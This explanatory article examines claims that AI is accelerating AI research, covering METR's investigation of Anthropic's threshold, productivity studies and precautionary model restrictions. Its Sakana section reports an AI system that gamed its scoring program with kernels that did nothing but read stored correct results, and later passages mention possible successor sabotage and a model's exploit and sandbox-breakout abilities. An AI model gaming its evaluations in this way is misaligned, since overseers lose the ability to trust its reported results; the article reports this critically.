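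Even that wouldn't double Anthropic's pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which, if compute stays the same, the overall speed-up is the gain in researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. By this formula, a 2.83x gain in output speeds up progress by 1.77x, and doubling the pace would take a gain of about 3.5x. Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that it was "well short of" a doubling could therefore be true even if its researchers were getting more than twice as much done.

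### More code, few more releases

Data from public software projects suggest that much of the extra code developers write with AI adds little to what they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases (finished versions that users can install).

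Lines of code rose far more, to about 17 times the earlier level. Anthropic's eightfold figure also counts lines, so it measures the stage of production where Demirer and colleagues found the largest increase and the weakest link to finished software. They also tracked four app marketplaces. Developers launched more new apps in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any.

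They explain the pattern by human bottlenecks such as reviewing code and preparing releases, and they estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, half of Kwa's minimum. With that elasticity, his formulas allow an eightfold rise in code only if coding had become about 270 times as fast and researchers spent 1.5 percent of their time on it, which nobody believes. If coding were ten times as fast, researchers would want only about three times as much code, and their total output would double. The other five-eighths of the code would be padding or work of little value.

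The two elasticities describe different things, since Demirer and colleagues measured the steps from code to release and Kwa models research. Demirer's study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which includes most of the code at an AI developer, and it judges quality only indirectly, from downloads and ratings. But its result is a good reason to treat Kwa's 2.83x as an upper estimate of the gain from coding alone. AI help with other research work would add further gains.

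Counts of AI-written code are even weaker evidence. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that such measures don't show how much more usable software exists. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, has guessed that even when AI writes 90 percent of a company's code, the company's engineers are probably less than twice as productive, because much of the new code has very low value.

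### Sakana's hundredfold speed-up

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that wrote and improved CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's chips. Sakana advertised kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, the standard software library for this work. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so Sakana seemed to have automated a valuable part of AI research.

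The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave more modest figures. It reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x on all 250. A few operations ran at least 50 times as fast. The company put these outliers in its headline, but they were also the results most likely to be errors.

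Outsiders found the problem within days. One user on X measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, traced the fault to a subtle bug in the code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. The system had learned to cheat the program that scored it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark Sakana had used, describes how such cheating can work. A kernel that does nothing can pass, and run very fast, if the scoring program reads its answer from memory that still holds the correct result.

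The claim had already spread. The newsletter Import AI (2025) covered it on 24 February, with a warning that some of the kernels were bogus. The technology site Hackster had published *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, and later placed Sakana's correction above the article. In the correction, Sakana apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised a revised paper.

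Lange, Sun and colleagues published revised results in September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13x. When they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws, it fell to 1.49x, so about three-quarters of the apparent gain had come from those tasks. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. On a more robust benchmark that the team built, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

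Sakana's system had a real ability, but the company had overstated it many times over. Outsiders could correct the claim quickly because Sakana had released the kernels for anyone to run. Nobody outside Anthropic can check that company's claim of an eightfold rise in code in the same way.

### Who gains from hype, and who pays

A startup that claims a breakthrough can attract customers and investors, and Sakana had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Larger companies have similar motives. In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals without this. He also thinks the S-1 plays down the dangers considerably.

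Anthropic also has a motive to understate progress, because reaching its threshold for AI research brings extra duties and scrutiny. A company in this position would like investors to believe that automation is moving fast and regulators to believe that the technology is manageable. These incentives are a reason to ask for the data behind both accounts, but they don't establish which one is wrong.

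Researchers who warn about AI can also benefit from their warnings. *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, an essay prompted by a dispute over tests for deceptive AI, considers the argument that alarming demonstrations are worthwhile because they bring in money and talent. Its author expects them to bring in more than they misdirect, but argues that they also risk the field's credibility, tie new resources to whichever threat was demonstrated, and make it harder to tell whether safety work is succeeding.

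There is little evidence for these harms. The essay offers arguments but no measurements, and nobody has shown how much funding or research effort was misdirected because of an inflated claim about automated research. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that such claims help sell unreliable systems to armed forces, but this is also mainly an argument about incentives.

The documented harms are smaller. Sakana's team had to redo its evaluation, and other researchers still have to clean up its published kernels. For *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), researchers comparing their own system with Sakana's on 59 problems had to review the fastest kernel for each problem, reject it if it cheated, and move on to the next. In METR's 2025 trial, developers lost time to tools they thought were helping. A company that makes the same mistake could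 lose time on every project without noticing, with no public embarrassment to correct it.

### When disbelief becomes the mistake

METR (2025) found that AI tools slowed developers down, but worried that people would conclude that the tools weren't capable or useful in general. Its own tests also showed AI systems completing tasks that take a person one to two hours, and improving quickly.

Some readers used the trial to dismiss later warnings. On LessWrong, wunan quoted a thread about a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. The model had nearly reached the top score on all of the company's tests of AI research, and heavy users on the staff reported a median productivity gain of 2x. One reader didn't believe the gain, because METR had shown that people overestimate such gains. But when a model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can't rule out that the model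 is much more capable. Anyone who also dismisses the staff reports has little evidence left that the model is safe.

Discounting self-reports by a fixed factor can change whether a company is judged to have crossed a threshold. In the 2025 trial, developers thought that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.49. In March 2026, the median respondent to a survey of Anthropic's staff reported a gain of 4x. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true gain of 4x would speed up progress by about 2.1x, which is above a threshold of 2x. If evaluators first divide the 4x by 1.49, they get a gain of 2.7x and an overall speed-up of 1.7x, and they report that the company is still below the threshold.

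Anthropic employees' reported 4x productivity gain is not reliable at face value, nor is it reliable when discounted for the overestimation found in METR's first experiment. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that Anthropic didn't make clear what the 4x measured, or how far the company itself believed it. If staff were thinking of speed, the figure overstates the increase in the value of their work. But the discount comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, and there is no reason to expect the same error from AI researchers using agents a year later. METR's second experiment probably underestimates the gain, which is another reason not to apply that discount.

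METR recommends that companies' surveys ask about value instead of speed, and that they question managers or staff who study productivity, who may judge the gain more accurately than the people using the tools. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly, so that it can compare their forecasts with their later reports. It has also suggested asking respondents what they would accept in exchange for giving up AI for a month, and then taking it away from some of them, which would give everyone a reason to answer carefully.

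## Measurements inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic changed its public position on its own threshold twice in 2026. In February it argued that the risk from automated research was very low. In August it reported that AI had made its research much faster, though by less than a factor of 2. In November it told investors that it had crossed the threshold. METR checked these claims, and by autumn it had seen far more of Anthropic's internal data than it had in the spring.

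### February: very low risk, on weak evidence

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in AI or any other field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the argument focused on whether Anthropic's models could automate research completely, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do the whole job.

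METR published a second version of its assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to account for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR still thought Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because by May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6 and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. The lack of public reports is useful evidence only about models that thousands of outsiders can try, and by the summer the models that mattered were available only to the developers' staff.

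### August: "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. By then, the company was using its best models throughout its research and engineering, and Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

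Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. It was less sure of this than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's report covered events only up to 15 July, so its evidence was a month old when it was published. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* observed that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review but did not.

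METR did review the report, along with a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that behind this criticism is an acceleration of 1.97, which METR calculated from Anthropic's private numbers. The figure appears in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI).

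Anthropic's statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would have been just as accurate if the figure had been 1.2, and readers couldn't tell which it was. Anthropic also can't have known that the true figure was below 2. METR later published an estimate of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the August figure was about as uncertain, there was close to an even chance that the true pace had already doubled.

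### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

On 12 August, two days before the August report came out, METR began a much deeper investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The investigation ended on 29 October, and METR published its findings on 5 November.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, the computing power used in many areas, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, counts of code, and internal documents on what AI had contributed by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

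Two Anthropic researchers met METR's staff often, collected data and commented on the analysis. METR believed that they knew as much as anyone at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help made the work possible, but it also meant that METR got much of its information from employees of the company it was assessing. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, as KSL reported.

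The main published result comes from METR, which plotted Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure that Anterola and colleagues used for their shared floor. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. If that is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two. According to Rodriguez, METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version gave a similar answer.

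METR's overall judgment allows for a wider range than the statistical interval. It believes Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR had not expected a doubling, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a company would normally have to increase its other inputs enormously to double its overall pace. Most of the METR staff on the project now accept the doubling, but they still disagree among themselves, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the findings.

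METR's estimate included three unreleased models, which made a large difference to the result. Anthropic finished training one in July, another between August and September, and the third between September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributed the difference between the two estimates to the newer models, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In September, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in the system card for Opus 5.5.

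An outsider who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of this reading but accepts that people could defend it until METR added the internal models. Anyone who judges a company by its products will therefore notice an acceleration late, by at least the time between training a model and releasing it.

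### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic's threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that they could have kept it going for a year. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

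Only a small part of the evidence for the 80 percent is public. One argument is that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, which weakens this argument. Researchers also described the change in interviews. One told METR that colleagues found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

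In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

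Greenblatt's rough formula, which raises the gain in researchers' output to the power 0.55, shows how far the polls are from the benchmark result. If everyone at Anthropic produced 12 times as much, the company's pace would rise by a factor of

$$12^{0.55} \approx 3.9,$$

which is twice what METR found. In the other direction, a pace of 1.9 would need only a 3.2-fold gain in output. Staff would then have overstated their gain almost fourfold, even though their research really had sped up. Anthropic is cautious about its own figures as well. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the company called its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

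Anthropic's Automation Index, which comes closer to measuring substitution, estimates the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from close to zero early in 2026 to 26 percent by August, a figure that critics of the company cite in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the company's data and expects Claude to be leading its internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. A forecast based on a few months of growth could easily be wrong by years, and leading a task under supervision falls short of choosing what to work on.

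Anthropic's staff told METR that, for now, the acceleration comes mostly from people using AI as an assistant and much less from AI working alone. METR had accused Anthropic in February of overlooking this possibility. A company that waited for a model to pass a test of fully independent research would have missed the acceleration.

### Has Anthropic met its own definition?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing an investigation by her colleagues, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing that threshold requires double both the earlier pace and the pace expected today without AI.

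These comparisons can give different answers. Let r be the current pace divided by the earlier pace, and s the share of the extra progress that comes from AI. Without AI, the pace would then be 1 + (1 − s)(r − 1) times the earlier one, so the ratio of the current pace to the pace without AI is

$$R = \frac{r}{1+(1-s)(r-1)}.$$

The table uses METR's estimate of 80 percent for s throughout.

| Estimate of the current pace | Against the earlier pace | Against the pace expected without AI |
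|---|---|---|
| METR's lower figure | 1.3x | 1.23x |
| METR's benchmark estimate | 1.9x | 1.61x |
| Anthropic's private numbers | 1.97x | 1.65x |
| METR's upper figure | 3x | 2.14x |

If s is 80 percent, Anthropic must progress at about 2.7 times its earlier pace to meet the threshold for AI having doubled its pace in the second sense. If s is 50 percent or less, no pace is fast enough. On this strict reading, METR's central estimates fall well short of the threshold. On a looser reading, which uses the earlier pace as the best estimate of what Anthropic would achieve without AI, the company is almost exactly at the threshold.

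Cotra's view is reasonable on the looser reading. Anthropic can also meet the threshold on the strict reading, because it counts expected as well as observed acceleration. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that seemed likely to stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

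### A one-off jump?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the benchmark scores show an acceleration by a factor of only about 1.4. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If METR fitted its line as though that jump were part of a steady trend, the line will be too steep.

Anterola and colleagues' figures fit Ord's account quite well. Their baseline is 16.4 points a year. A year at 1.9 times that rate adds 31 points and a year at 1.4 times adds 23, so Ord's account requires a jump of about 8 points to make up the difference. Anthropic gained 16 points between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. At 1.4 times the baseline, it would have gained about 8 of those without a jump, which leaves 8 for the jump.

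METR's finding about compute doesn't fully address Ord's argument, because a company can increase its training compute at a steady average rate and still use it in a few large steps, each of which raises scores suddenly. The models that came after Mythos are a better test. In the six months after a one-off jump, a company progressing at 1.9 times the baseline would gain about 16 points, and one progressing at 1.4 times would gain about 11. The internal models are evidence against a jump followed by a return to the old rate, but it is hard to establish the 4- or 5-point difference between these two rates from three models.

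Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its evidence that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair reply to the charge that METR simply misread a graph, but the public has to trust evidence it can't see.

### Other reasons to doubt the doubling

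Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than they did. If it was catching up, that could explain part of the acceleration without AI, since a company can move faster when others have already shown what works. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked what he could of METR's result with public data. According to Rodriguez, he had expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced by it.

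METR concedes that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate an acceleration measured against that period. If a more typical baseline were 20 percent higher, the same recent progress would amount to an acceleration by a factor of about 1.6.

The index also consists mainly of tasks that a program can check, and AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to score, such as the research papers that Kirgis and colleagues tested. METR notes that the index can also understate AI's progress. Progress on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, yet AI systems have started to solve famous open problems. METR may also have underestimated the pace if the most recent rises in some growth rates continue.

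These objections mostly concern the size of the acceleration. Even by Ord's figure, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it previously made in 17 months. But the size matters to a company with a threshold at 2, which would have years to prepare if the figure is 1.4 and little or no time if it is 1.9.

### What the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its findings did depend on that material. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for questions of this importance.

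The hidden evidence might not settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outside experts who read the full report might therefore reach different figures from METR's, which is a good reason to let several of them read it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though the amount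 was hard to state exactly.

His argument supports keeping the technical methods secret, but it is a weaker reason for withholding evidence from people who would be bound to keep it confidential. Mowshowitz suggests the US Congress should demand the full report, following a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company.

Anthropic has since agreed to narrower limits for other work. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR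 can publicly dispute these redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide. Anthropic itself chose METR for this role, which critics consider a threat to an evaluator's independence.

### The forecasters who expected less

METR's report changed the minds of several people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula appears above, had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made him think superintelligence within one or two years was much more likely. Rodriguez reported that Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year.

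Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that they were surprised. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same trend for some time, and that people who now had to change their forecasts should ask why they had discounted those accounts. Greenblatt's error is a warning for anyone who regards scepticism as the safe default. He had a quantitative model of diminishing returns and limited compute, and still expected much less than METR found.

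But the forecasters read the same redacted report as everyone else, so their revised forecasts don't independently confirm the doubling. If METR is wrong, the forecasts are wrong too. Ord's 1.4 would still be slightly above Greenblatt's range.

### Anthropic's statement to investors

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its sale of shares that it had crossed its threshold. The company based this on how fast it was already progressing and what it expected from its next models. It announced no response and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

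The setting makes the statement hard to interpret. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing of 10 November, offered shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and its selling shareholders and value it at up to about $1.02 trillion. A company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, so Anthropic has a strong reason to disclose a threshold it believes it has met. It also has a commercial reason to advertise this, since its business plan depends on AI that improves AI. Both reasons would apply even if the underlying estimate were wrong.

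METR had published its findings in the same month, and Anthropic's private figure had been close to 2 since the summer. The filing probably contains little about the pace of research that the company didn't know when METR finished its work, but the company had become willing to say that the threshold applied.

On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy, along with new steps on safety and security. One such step is the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic adopted in November, which gives staff time to examine a new model before using it to help build its successor. But in its October prospectus, Anthropic had told investors that it would not pace its development alone. As Mowshowitz read the prospectus, Anthropic wanted the whole industry to act together, except in hosting outside evaluators.

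Rodriguez wants Anthropic to adopt security that could stop the best-resourced hackers in the world, but Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to reaching that standard unilaterally. People who hear that a company has crossed a threshold it set for itself may expect much stronger safeguards than the company has promised.

### OpenAI has a higher line

METR's investigation covered only Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That target describes what a system should be able to do, and it can't be converted into an acceleration factor.

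OpenAI's threshold is about five times the 2024 pace of research. METR's upper figure for Anthropic is 3 times, so OpenAI would not have reached its threshold even if its research had sped up as much as Anthropic's. That figure is also below the shared minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose. If Anthropic announces that it has crossed a threshold and OpenAI does not, research at the two companies may still have sped up equally.

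METR's June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol could not have settled this either. It relied partly on a comparison with rival models, which is a poor way to detect an acceleration that all the companies share. It also covered a single model that OpenAI was about to release, whereas the clearest signs at Anthropic came from models it had not released and from records of how its staff worked.

OpenAI could invite a similar investigation. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. It later reported that Anthropic had become more open in its negotiations.

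### What a wrong call would have cost

Twelve weeks passed between Anthropic's August report and METR's findings. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it once made in almost 23 weeks. If it had already crossed the threshold in August, it did not recognize this for all twelve weeks, and it finished training two more powerful internal models before it accepted that stronger safeguards were due.

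The logs and model checks that Anthropic attaches to the threshold are most useful while new models are in training. If a model had sabotaged its successor during those weeks, Anthropic would have had poorer records for detecting it. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that this happened. Anthropic was also already working on some of the safeguards, so waiting reduced protection by less than a complete lack of safeguards would have.

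METR's investigation shortened the delay before Anthropic reassessed its August conclusion. Anthropic's first two Risk Reports came out six months apart, so waiting for the third would have left that conclusion in place until about February 2027.

If Ord is instead right, declaring the threshold met in August would have required extra staff time and brought Anthropic more scrutiny shortly before it sold shares. But Anthropic later delayed training and moved staff to safety work without relying on the threshold, so it evidently considered burdens of that kind acceptable.

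The damage to public trust is harder to estimate. Forecasters have brought forward their dates for superintelligence, and newspapers around the world have reported that Anthropic's progress has doubled. If the next few models show a pace of 1.4, some readers will conclude that METR and Anthropic raised a false alarm, even though METR's range included 1.4. Anthropic made this more likely by telling investors that it had crossed the threshold without mentioning the uncertainty METR had stated.

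In August, there was close to an even chance that the pace had doubled. Under the earlier rule for the action probability, this roughly means that waiting was less harmful in expectation only if a missed capability would do about as little harm as a false alarm. Few people who worry about automated research would accept that assumption, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own reasons for having a threshold.

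The strict reading makes the decision much closer. A bell-shaped curve fitted to the logarithm of METR's benchmark interval gives about a 5 percent chance that the pace is more than 2.7 times the earlier one, the level Anthropic would need if AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain. In August, a company with the costs in the worked example, where the action probability was 4.8 percent, would have been almost indifferent between acting and waiting. A slightly higher estimate of AI's share would have justified acting.

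## What early alarms have cost

AI developers have several times restricted a model before they were sure it was dangerous. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019, ChatGPT agent in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. GPT-2 came before companies had capability thresholds. In the other three cases, the company made a precautionary determination, meaning that it treated the model as having reached a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

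These cases concern biology, cyberattacks and general misuse, so they bear on automated research only by analogy. The main difference is that safeguards against misuse mostly hinder customers, while a restriction on automated research would hinder the developer's own staff. Astra is the closest match, because OpenAI also delayed its own research.

### GPT-2 and nine months of waiting

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, its evidence of danger was a collection of text samples. On subjects the web covers heavily, the model wrote something reasonable about half the time. OpenAI decided not to release the full version, reasoning that people could use it to write fake news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

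The restriction was fairly light. OpenAI immediately published a version 8 percent the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. It added a quarter-size version in May, a half-size version in August and the full model in November. It used the time between releases to study risks and benefits, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

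Outside researchers waited nine months for OpenAI to release the full version of GPT-2. According to a review of the year by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, many accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and many felt that withholding the model made its results harder to check. People in AI policy mostly approved. The delay did little to keep others from getting the technology. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large.

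While OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model, it and its partners learned more about the risks of releasing it. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the half-size model that was already public. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but when OpenAI published the full version, it had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller ones.

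The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that the harms feared from GPT-2 never materialised partly because alternatives had become available. Their availability better explains why OpenAI stopped withholding the model than why the harms didn't occur. If people could already get similar models and didn't visibly misuse them, GPT-2 probably wasn't much use for causing harm.

The longest-lasting harm may be to OpenAI's reputation. People still remember the company for declaring GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a claim that turned out to be wrong. That phrase doesn't appear in the announcement, in which OpenAI expressed a worry and admitted its doubts.

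### Two biology alarms that nobody has settled

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic didn't know whether Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related test tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before.

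Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate models that scan conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of material, at first only material about biological weapons. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights, so that stealing them would take long enough to be noticed.

The classifiers used what Anthropic described as a moderate amount of extra computing power, and Anthropic considered it inevitable that they would wrongly block some requests. Organisations that passed its checks could get exemptions. Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards after its previous launch, partly to practise before it needed them. If a later model was going to need them, Anthropic would have had to do much of the engineering work a few months later even without the alarm.

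OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI rated it "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so. The agent would refuse requests that might be meant to help someone make a bioweapon, and other systems would flag suspicious requests for experts to review. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such measures. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as an example for other developers.

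Neither company has since shown that its alarm was right or wrong. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating at release and again said that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic had said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. By February 2026, its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported had ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

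An alarm that nobody can prove false won't embarrass the company that raised it, but the company also has no obvious time to lift the restriction. As in the decision-theory example, the costs build up the longer the restriction lasts. Light safeguards can run for much longer before these costs matter. A classifier that costs a tenth as much per week as a halt in development can run for 60 weeks before it costs as much as a six-week halt.

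### Astra and an alarm that proved right

The next case moved much faster. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls.

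On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

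If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have spent those 25 days developing a Critical model under weaker controls. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the precaution. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and a significant number of other Astra projects remained paused in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety research to the new secure systems first, which limited the delay to that research, one of the effects that critics of pauses worry about most.

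Monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it covered. A lab that devoted half its computing power to such use would need about 10 percent more in total to do the same work.

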